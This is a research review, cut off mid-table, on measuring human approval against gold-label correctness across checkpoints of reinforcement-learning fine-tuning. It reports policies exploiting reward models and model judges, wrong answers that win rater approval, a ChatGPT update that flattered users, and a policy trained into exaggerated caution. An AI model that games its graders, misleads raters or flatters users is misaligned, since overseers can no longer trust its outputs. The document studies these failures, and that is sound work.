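# Tracking human approval and correctness across checkpoints of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

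## What is measured and why it is followed through training

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Developers run this stage after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text, and usually after training it to imitate good example answers. Tracking human approval and correctness across checkpoints means testing the model at several points during fine-tuning. At each point, people judge a sample of the model's answers without seeing the answer key, which evaluators use separately to check whether those answers are correct. The purpose is to detect whether the model is learning to get more of its answers accepted without answering more accurately.

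### How the training works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the reinforcement-learning loop. The developers give the model a prompt and have it write responses. They rate the responses using a set of reward signals, then update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. One pass through this loop is a training step, and a run may have a couple of hundred steps or many thousands.

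The model being trained is called the *policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the language-model version is simpler than the classical one, in that the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the score usually applies to the whole answer.

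The *training reward* is the score that the run maximizes. It can come from a test suite that runs the policy's code, from a second language model acting as a judge, or from a *reward model*, which is trained on human preferences to score answers. People seldom score the answers themselves, because a run needs too many scores. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on human comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then used it to score the policy's answers to another 31,000. Many runs also penalize distance from the starting model, so they maximize the average reward minus a constant times that distance. The penalty limits how far the policy can move from the starting model to raise its score, but it does not change how answers are scored.

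During training, the software periodically saves a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*. A checkpoint doesn't change after it is saved, so an evaluator can give the same questions to the checkpoints from steps 50 and 500 on the same day and shuffle the answers before anyone judges them.

### One answer, three verdicts

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions on English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of the questions are on fiction, chiefly science fiction. One asks what a character called Russell fears most. Suppose the policy has to choose between "being lost and alone", which is right, and "losing his mind", which is wrong, and then argue for its choice. It picks the wrong answer and supports it with two quotations from the story.

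The reward model might give this answer a high score because the argument is orderly and cites evidence. That score is the training reward, so the next update would make such answers a little more likely.

A *rater* is a person who judges the policy's answers, usually under a time limit. The *approval rate* is the share of answers that raters accept as correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes with the story, the question, the two options and the policy's argument. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens properly, so the rater skims, finds the quotations in the story, and accepts the answer.

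The *gold label* is the best available judgment of whether the answer is correct. The evaluator hides it from the raters and keeps it out of training. For *QuALITY*, Pang and colleagues had three to five people read each text without a time limit, added the question writer's answer, and took the majority vote. The answer about Russell is wrong by that label. *Correctness* is the share of answers that are correct by the gold label.

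Hurried and careful judgments can differ greatly. When Pang and colleagues gave readers only 40 seconds to search the text and five more to answer, the majority of those readers got about half of the questions wrong. The majority vote of new readers with no time limit matched the gold label on 93.5% of a sample of 367 questions. The label is therefore good but fallible, which is why its definition includes "best available".

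The three-way distinction comes from Wen and colleagues, who write the quantities as R^train, R^human and R\*. Developers want R\*, but it is too expensive to collect at scale, so in practice they evaluate with R^human. Because R^human is too slow for a training loop, they optimize R^train, an automatic imitation of it. Most uses of a language model have too few gold labels to train on instead. An evaluation of this kind uses tasks that do have gold labels, in order to detect a change that would otherwise go unnoticed.

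### How approval can rise without correctness

A policy can raise its score on the story question by finding the right answer more often or by arguing better for whatever answer it gives, and the training update does not distinguish between the two. If the policy cannot work out what Russell fears, it can only raise its score by arguing better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to compression. A single score has to stand for many qualities, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same number. Early in training, high scores tend to go with real quality. Further training moves the policy toward kinds of answers that were rare in the scorer's training data, and there the score follows surface features. Lambert separates this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples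 but badly on new examples of the same task. Here the policy may score well on new examples too, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

A model that learns to exploit its reward model will not necessarily mislead people too, because the raters who judge checkpoints take no part in the training. Some exploits raise a score without misleading anyone. Wen and colleagues recall a summarization model whose barely readable summaries scored high on a word-overlap metric, though any reader would have rejected them. They expect other exploits to carry over to people because the reward model is trained on human judgments. If people overrate answers that have a confident tone or a quoted passage, the reward model will probably overrate them too, so an answer optimized for reward may also win human approval. This hypothesis about people is plausible, but a rising training reward cannot confirm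 it.

A convincing wrong answer can look ordinary. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school arithmetic problems, with rewards from a model judge (a language model that judges answers in place of a rater). In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. At training step 57, the policy correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

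Approval alone cannot reveal such cases, because a rater who is fooled by a wrong answer records the same verdict as one who recognizes a right answer. Suppose that raters accept 60 of 100 answers at one checkpoint and 75 at a later one. The policy may now answer 15 more questions correctly, or it may answer no more correctly than before while raters accept 15 more wrong answers. Only the gold labels can distinguish the two. In an extreme case reported in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 over two rounds of training, while accuracy on a hidden answer check stayed near 0.20. Zhou had deliberately kept the policy from reasoning at length, which held accuracy low and left many wrong answers that could be made more convincing. When the policy could reason step by step, the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only about a tenth. The size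 of the effect thus depends heavily on how much the policy gets wrong to begin with.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, with an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals. Before release, the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. This case involved flattery rather than wrong answers, and there was no gold label, but the gap in measurement was similar. OpenAI measured approval, but none of the evaluations that decided the release measured flattery.

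### What a series of checkpoints adds

Testing the policy only after training, or once before and once after, shows at best that something changed, but not when the change began, which is hard to predict. Wang tested twelve pairings of policy and judge every five to ten steps, in runs of 150 to 250 steps, and recorded when each judge had lost 30% of its initial ability to reject wrong answers. On average, this happened around step 13 in the fastest pairing and around step 49 in the slowest. Chance matters as well. In four runs of the same pairing that differed only in their random seed, the judge lost half of that ability at steps 51, 88 and 90, and in one case not within 150 steps. *SimHack* (2026), which recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks step by step, likewise found that the onset of reward exploitation depends on the training recipe and chance as well as on the starting model's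 tendency to exploit its reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the onset varied with the weakness being exploited. Policies tended to exploit a grader's preference for a certain tone or vocabulary early, and its preference for self-praise later.

A careful test of the scorer before training cannot replace measurements across checkpoints. Some of the automatic checkers in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) wrongly accepted answers within some range of the correct one. A checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer accepted fewer of them at the start than a checker that accepted them on both sides. But training against the one-sided checker ended worse, apparently because it pushed the policy steadily in one direction.

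A series also shows whether correctness improved before it stalled or fell. Two runs may end at the same correctness, one after a rise and a decline and the other after no rise at all. Stopping earlier would have kept the gain in the first run, but in the second it would only have saved computing time, and the developers have to look at the reward or the recipe. Wang's runs were mostly of the second kind. No pairing gained more than 0.04 in average accuracy at any tested step, and under the weaker judges accuracy fell, in one case from 0.33 to 0.02, while the judge came to accept nearly everything. To find out whether the judge's reward was the cause, Wang repeated the recipe with gold labels as the reward. The larger policy then gained about 0.05, so the judge's reward does explain that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with gold labels, so its flat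 accuracy may be due as much to the recipe as to the judge.

Measuring throughout training helps a team choose which checkpoint to keep. In a training run in *Autorubric* (2026), a framework in which language models grade answers against written criteria, the average score on 81 held-out prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and had fallen to 0.629 by step 45. Training continued to step 49, but the team had tested the policy every five steps, so it could report the version from step 25. Testing only the final version would not have revealed that an earlier one scored higher. The peak probably overstates the chosen checkpoint's quality, because it is the highest of ten noisy measurements on the same prompts used to select that checkpoint. The score also came from a grading model, so it shows when that model's approval peaked, but it can't establish when correctness did. In 2025, OpenAI also solved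 a problem by returning to an earlier version, but only after the faulty one had reached the public.

Whether a developer has time to act depends on how quickly the change happens once it begins. In Wang's fastest pairing, the judge went from the milder mark to the stricter one in about six steps (13 to 19). With the larger policy and the strongest judge, the same change took about 45 steps (45 to 90). A test every ten steps would give useful warning in the second case but almost none in the first. Human rating adds further delay, since 250 answers at three minutes each take twelve and a half hours per checkpoint. A developer who wants to act on the result must either pause the run or let it continue and be ready to discard the steps taken in the meantime.

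### The two questions, and how little of the evidence is human

In practice, we need to know which patterns in the approval and correctness curves are a reliable warning that a policy is becoming more convincing without becoming more correct, and how early they appear. We also need to know how much rater time, how many gold labels and how much computing it takes to measure the curves well enough to see those patterns.

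Direct evidence from people is scarce on both. The longest published series with human raters and gold labels appears to have three points. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy on grade-school mathematics with correctness as the reward. Contractors then judged solutions from the start of training, step 3,000 and step 7,000, with 45 seconds for each solution. The policy became much more accurate over training, but its solutions grew long and later largely unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Correctness did rise, so this failure differs from the one in the story example, but it shows that people's ability to check a policy can change during a run. The measurements are thousands of steps apart, so they cannot show when the change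 began. Contractors also judged several rounds of a second training method, but each round restarted from the same initial model, so those results are not points along a single run.

Wen and colleagues collected human ratings only before and after training, and reported that approval rose while correctness barely changed. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute this finding in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the original code had truncated the stories. When they reran one setting with full stories, a newer model and other fixes, correctness rose from 49% to 72%, but the rerun had no human raters. The curves with measurements close enough together that they could show when approval and correctness begin to diverge all come from model judges and other automatic scorers. No one has yet measured whether the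 ratings of hurried people would follow the same course.

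## What reward overoptimization curves predict about human approval

Research on *overoptimization* is the nearest guide to how human approval might behave during a run. Overoptimization means training past the point where raising a proxy score stops improving what the proxy stands for. A proxy is a score that replaces something harder to measure, as a reward model replaces people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tracked a proxy score and a more trustworthy score together as optimization went on. Tracking approval and correctness across checkpoints borrows this design, but it treats human approval as a measure that may be unreliable, whereas the paper used human preference as the standard for judging the proxy.

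### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues studied how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before its answers get worse. The experiment needed many measurements of small differences, and human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this model's score as the "gold" score, so answers it scored higher counted as better by definition.

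They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model. They used 100,000 pairs of answers, each marked with the gold model's choice, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. In each experiment they optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a single proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score along the way. The gold score did not influence the optimization. It served the same purpose as gold labels in an evaluation of correctness, but measuring it took only computing time, so they could do it as often as they liked.

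The experiments used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the answer the proxy scores highest is kept. A larger n means stronger optimization.

With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimization.

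### KL divergence as the horizontal axis

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by *KL divergence*, which expresses how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. To estimate it, one samples answers from the current policy, divides each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and takes the logarithm. The average of these logarithms estimates the KL divergence, in nats if the logarithm is natural. A value of 100 nats means that typical answers have become e^100 times as probable, but a hundred-token answer needs an average of only one nat per token to reach it.

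For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula for the KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

The horizontal axis of their curves is d, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain the reason for using the square root in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the policy has not changed, so for a small change it grows with the square of the change. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because the starting model had not been tuned for that reward. The reward should therefore grow in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and they found this relationship to be roughly linear through most of their training.

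Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues saw KL divergence grow roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root, d, therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so within one such run a curve plotted against d looks much like one plotted against checkpoint step.

The KL divergence between language models is estimated from samples, and the estimate is noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) compares the ordinary sampling estimate with a lower-variance one, using each to compute the KL penalty during training. Training with the lower-variance estimate gave high rewards at a lower KL divergence. Two runs with the same nominal penalty may therefore follow different curves because their software estimates KL divergence differently.

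### The two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R with a different formula for each method:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores zero, and the unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises, and β how fast further optimization erodes the gain. Both depend on the proxy, although for reinforcement learning α could stay the same across proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew.

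"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found its formulas by trying out candidates rather than deriving them from a theory. It chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then matched new data up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but an alternative without that defect extrapolated much worse.

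Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1, and its height is β times the distance d at that point.

If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.3 in a reinforcement-learning run, the gold score peaks at about 3.1, where log d = 2.33, d is about 10.3 and the KL divergence is about 106 nats. The score returns to zero, the level of the starting policy, at d = 28, or about 786 nats.

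The reinforcement-learning curve has the same shape for all positive values of α and β. If u is the distance as a fraction of the peak distance, the gold score as a fraction of its peak is u(1 − log u). The policy has 85% of its maximum gain halfway to the peak and still has 61% at twice the peak distance. The curve is very flat around the peak. In the example, the gold score stays within 5% of its maximum from about 52 to 188 nats. A small sample of human ratings or gold labels would be unlikely to locate such a peak. The slowing before it should be easier to see, since the second half of the distance to the peak adds only 15% of the gain while the proxy score keeps rising.

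Forecasting the peak from early checkpoints is risky because, under the formula, its position depends exponentially on the ratio of α to β. If β is 0.25 instead of 0.3, the peak moves from 106 to 403 nats, and if β is 0.35, it moves to 41. An evaluator with a handful of noisy early measurements could hardly tell these three values of β apart.

### Noise explains a gap but not a fall

A proxy score can rise more than the gold score even if the two differ only by random noise unrelated to quality. Picking answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

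If quality X and noise Z are independent and normally distributed, and both average zero, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score x is

E[X | X + Z = x] = x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When the proxy contains as much noise as quality, a two-point gain in proxy score brings a one-point gain in quality. The fraction of the gain that reflects quality is always positive, so higher proxy scores still mean better answers on average. Noise of this kind widens the gap between the proxy and gold scores throughout training, but it never makes the gold score fall.

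The gold score did fall, so there must have been another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They think the α term mostly reflects noise and the β term mostly reflects this failure on unfamiliar answers. That interpretation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

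The size of the gap between reward and quality is therefore weak evidence by itself that training has started to reduce quality. The gap can widen while quality steadily improves, so it is necessary to check whether quality is rising or falling across checkpoints.

A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, may not prevent the fall in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there. The penalized run settled closer to the starting model, much as it would have if stopped early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a penalized run can still overoptimize when the penalty is too weak, and a run that levels off has not necessarily reached the best checkpoint.

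### Experiments with human raters

Two groups had already collected human ratings at several strengths of optimization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. To see what heavy optimization does, they trained policies with different KL penalties against an early version of their reward model. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by the original posters.

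Light optimization improved the summaries, according to the labelers. With more optimization, their preference fell below what the reward model predicted and then declined, until the reward model's scores were negatively related to human preference. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall, but here the gold curve came from human judgments. Each point was a separate training run, so the points are only analogous to a series of checkpoints. The analogy is reasonable because a KL penalty was found to act like early stopping.

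Readers could easily tell that the summaries at the far end of the curve were bad. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the overoptimized policy, at about 250 nats, wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a profane plea for help. The summary kept the gist of the post, but its style raised the reward even though readers disliked it.

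Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, came closer to a true checkpoint series by having crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training. They describe this as a rigorous but slow and expensive test of the reward model, and they ran it for their final models. At each turn of a conversation, two snapshots each offered a reply, and the crowdworker chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to compute Elo scores, the type of rating used in chess.

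Crowdworkers' preference for the policies grew significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Part of the discrepancy came from a difference in prompts rather than from exploitation of the reward model. During training, the reward model scored single replies to existing conversations, whereas in the human test the snapshots had also written the earlier replies. Scoring the crowdworkers' conversations with the reward model removed a significant part of the discrepancy. Researchers who compare training reward with human approval should therefore measure both on the same prompts, or they may mistake a difference between prompts for overoptimization. The experiment had no gold labels for correctness, so it cannot show whether the replies became more correct as crowdworkers' preference for them grew.

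To check for overoptimization at lower cost, Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They optimized policies against the first model and tested them with the second. The two models' scores matched early in training but later diverged, with the test model giving lower scores. This check detects when a policy exploits the peculiarities of one reward model. It would miss errors that both models learned from the same kind of rater, which are the errors most likely to mislead people.

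Another of their runs shows the risk of relying on a single average, because a curve that pooled helpfulness and harmlessness scores could have looked healthy throughout. The policy had learned to answer every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as advising users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. Its harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the reward model's data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. The researchers concluded that the run was overoptimized for harmlessness and probably underoptimized for helpfulness.

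One remedy for overoptimization is to collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model and start again. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of repeating this, assuming that the coefficients α and β stay constant and the distances add up. After k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k, the final gold score is d(α − β log d + β log k). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak k times as far out as with a single round. The formula must fail for very short rounds, but it implies that a series of checkpoints spanning a change of reward model combines several curves. A renewed rise after such a change would not show that the earlier decline was spurious.

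### Later evidence and a theory of the limit

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the fall requires a separate reward model. It studies methods such as direct preference optimization, which train a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The experiments trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, with three objectives and seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often a policy's summary beat the one in the dataset.

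As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three objectives. When the KL constraint was loose, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. Training loss and the policy's accuracy at telling better answers from worse ones both had little relation to its win rate, so neither could replace testing the answers.

The largest model, when trained with an objective called IPO, showed little or no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula, which is another reason not to extrapolate from the formula. The study is also less direct evidence about human approval than Stiennon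 and colleagues' work, because its better measure was a model judge and its training was not reinforcement learning.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, gave a theoretical account of how much improvement preference data can support. They model the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Someone compares M pairs of answers, and a policy uses the results to choose an answer while staying within a KL divergence of K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. They prove that the average gain is at most

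σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit, σ√(2K), follows from a general inequality for KL divergence, which bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. This sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The result gives a theoretical basis for the square-root growth in the earlier experiments. The second limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about the rest, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

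The ceiling therefore rises very slowly with more data. With p set to 1 for simplicity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

A test of the prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the logarithm fit slightly better than the predicted curve. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the predicted curve fit better by a statistically significant margin. The test selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model without training a policy,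 and no people took part.

The theory allows the gold score to either level off or peak and then fall. The proofs assume that the proxy is the expected gold reward given the data, so the average proxy score of the chosen answers equals their average gold score. Once optimization has used up the information in the data, continuing it neither raises nor lowers the gold score. The gold score falls only when the proxy's errors are more systematic, as those of trained reward models generally are.

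### When human preference is the suspect

Taken literally, these results predict that human approval will rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human raters, and Stiennon and colleagues found such a rise and fall with real raters. The concern that a policy is becoming more convincing without becoming more correct involves nearly the opposite pattern, in which approval keeps rising after correctness has stopped improving.

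Gao and colleagues studied the mismatch between a reward model and its labels. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot capture a separate mismatch, between the labels and what people really want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

One of their sample questions is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55. This counts as an improvement on the gold curve, even though the answer went from right to wrong. It is a single question, but nothing in the experiment's design prevents such cases.

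Human preference was an imperfect standard even before anyone optimized against it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note that annotators agreed with one another only 68% of the time in the work of Stiennon and colleagues and 72% in the InstructGPT project, and argue that this makes the idea of a true reward problematic. Ordinary disagreement is mostly noise that averages out over many raters, but errors that raters share remain in the average. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers in an earlier summarization project gave high marks to summaries the researchers thought fairly poor. For their own project, they gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and these labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Some of the gap between approval and quality may therefore come from how the raters were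 prepared, regardless of what the policy has learned.

An evaluation of checkpoints has three curves, for training reward, approval and correctness, where Gao and colleagues had two. If the policy learns a style that only the reward model scores highly, as in the gymnastics summary, approval falls and reveals the problem. But if raters also overvalue what the policy learns, approval can rise with the reward while correctness stalls.

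The most common case may be that raters share some, but not all, of the reward model's errors. Approval might then peak later than correctness. Suppose both followed the reinforcement-learning formula with α = 1, and β were 0.3 for approval and 0.35 for correctness. Correctness would peak at 41 nats and approval at 106. Between those points, approval would gain another 9% while correctness lost 16% of what it had gained. This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the two peaks with people. But it shows that correctness could already be falling at checkpoints before approval starts to fall.

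### Shares, distances and shapes that do not carry over

Correctness is a share of answers, so it lies between 0 and 1, while a reward score has no limits. Both formulas eventually predict values below any floor, but a share cannot fall below 0. Bai and colleagues' reward model converts a difference in score into a probability of being preferred, and increasing a lead from 2 points to 4 raises that probability only from 88% to 98%. Approval or correctness may level off in the same way simply because it is near its ceiling. Rafailov and colleagues did fit one of the formulas to win rates, which are also shares, but a good fit within the observed range is weak evidence about values outside it.

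The ceiling also limits how much false approval a test can reveal. If 90% of a policy's answers are correct, approval can exceed correctness by at most ten percentage points, however persuasive the wrong answers are. An answer to a question with a single correct solution is either right or wrong, whereas a reward score also reflects small changes in quality. The smooth curves of Gao and colleagues come from averaging such scores, and the same number of right-or-wrong labels would usually produce a noisier curve.

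KL divergence, the horizontal axis of these curves, is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality at the same reward, but reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model. Choosing the best of 512 summaries gave a divergence of 5.2 nats, compared with 18 for their final reinforcement-learning policy of the same size. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods because some changes to a policy increase it without affecting either score, while small, well-aimed changes can alter the policy's behavior greatly. For the same reason, the data-based budget of Aouad and colleagues can't serve as a stopping rule for reinforcement learning, where much of the divergence may not increase reward.

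KL divergence also depends on answer length. The KL divergence of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, so a policy that starts writing longer answers can move further from the initial policy without changing more per token. Within one run, it is therefore safer to plot results against the training step and record KL divergence as well. Gao and colleagues found that their two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. For comparisons across recipes, it may therefore help to plot approval and correctness against training reward too, provided that the runs share a reward model.

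No particular curve shape is certain to appear. Crowdworkers preferred Bai and colleagues' later policies, but by less than predicted, and Rafailov and colleagues' largest IPO model hardly declined. In some runs with model judges, accuracy never rose. Gao and colleagues also caution that their formulas may no longer hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were not. An evaluator who waits for correctness to peak and fall could therefore miss a policy whose correctness stays level while more and more of its wrong answers win approval.

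## Choosing the tasks, the gold labels and the checkpoints

An evaluator first needs questions whose answers are hard for raters to check but can be checked reliably in some other way. If raters can check every answer, approval will follow correctness, and the evaluation cannot detect persuasion. Without a reliable check, there is no correctness curve to compare with approval.

### Making a checkable task hard for raters

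Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for such tasks, called *sandwiching*, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The model is more capable at the task than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without help from the more capable group, which can then judge the result. In one of Cotra's examples, a model translates between two languages, and the people supervising it know only one of them well.

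In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) simplified their experiment by using existing answer keys instead of experts. An evaluation of checkpoints can do the same, with raters as the non-experts and gold labels in place of the experts.

There are three common ways to put raters at a disadvantage:

- **A time limit.** Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes for a question on a *QuALITY* story. Without help, they answered 49% of the four-option questions correctly.
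- **Less expertise.** The same study used exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. Unaided participants got 57% right.
- **Withheld information.** Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, let the arguing models read an article but showed the judge, also a language model, only the passages they quoted.

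A time limit is the easiest to adjust, and other people can produce the gold labels by taking longer, but it mostly produces errors made in haste. Withholding the source creates a large gap, but raters then can't look beyond the quotations. A lack of expertise is closest to ordinary use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, studies people who ask a model for software they could not reliably verify. However, expertise varies between raters and is hard to control.

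The evaluator should test the raters before the evaluation begins. Bowman and colleagues had to exclude one of the five participants on each task because that person did too well alone, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. They acknowledge that this biased the sample. Setting the rule for excluding raters in advance makes such a bias easier to judge.

It also helps to know what raters would answer without the policy's argument, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of their final accuracy they had before reading it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a model's arguments. When two models debated, the share of correct judgments rose from 41% to 58%. When a single model argued for an assigned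 answer, which is closer to what a rater of one policy sees, the share went from 51% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The task must also suit the policy. The policy should get a good share of the questions wrong at the start, to leave room for false approval. It also needs all the material required to answer. The policies of Wen and colleagues received truncated stories, which made some questions unanswerable.

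### Whether results carry over to tasks nobody can check

Cotra argues that sandwiching is a small version of the long-run problem of having to supervise models more capable than ourselves. In both cases, people judge work they cannot verify. The suspected cause of false approval is also the same, since training can reward whatever people overrate, whether or not an answer key exists. With sandwiching, researchers can discover the mistakes before they do harm.

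One objection is that the judge's disadvantage is artificial. Kenton and colleagues expect the future gap between people and models to include reasoning and knowledge as well as access to a text. In their study, judges who lacked the article were more accurate after reading a debate than when answering alone, but the results were mixed on tasks with no hidden article. So the effect of training on approval may also depend on the kind of disadvantage the judge has. Bowman and colleagues add that their multiple-choice questions are of a type common on the web, so the model had in effect trained on similar ones.

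A more serious objection is that tasks with gold labels may not represent tasks without them. A task has gold labels because people can find its errors with enough effort, and errors in work that can't be checked may be of a different kind. A policy might also learn to be accurate on tasks where its reward was accurate and only persuasive on others. Experiments on checkable tasks alone can't rule this out.

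These objections matter more when an evaluation finds no gap between approval and correctness, because harder tasks may still produce one. If a gap appears where experts can expose the errors, there is little reason to trust the same training recipe where they can't. The size of the gap and when it appears probably carry over least to other tasks, since both depend on the raters' disadvantage. An evaluator can test this by giving the same checkpoints two kinds of task, such as stories under a time limit and science questions for non-specialists. A gap that widens on both is less likely to result from haste alone.

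*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial substitute for gold labels on tasks that lack them. Critic models look for a specific error in an answer, such as a false step in a proof. Adjudicators check only that alleged error, and people decide disputed cases. A confirmed error proves the answer wrong, but an answer that survives may still be wrong. If every confirmed error is real, the share of surviving answers is an upper limit on correctness. With 80% approval and 65% survival, the approval gap is at least 15 percentage points. Marro and colleagues also fail answers that are too obscure to check, but this calculation should not count those as failures, since some may be right.

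The trend in survival is harder to interpret, because critics can be misled much as raters can. If a policy's errors become harder to find, survival will rise along with approval even if correctness does not.

### What each kind of gold label misses

| Gold label | Wrong answers it may pass | Right answers it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Untimed expert panel | Errors that most members overlook | Answers that depend on knowledge the panel lacks |
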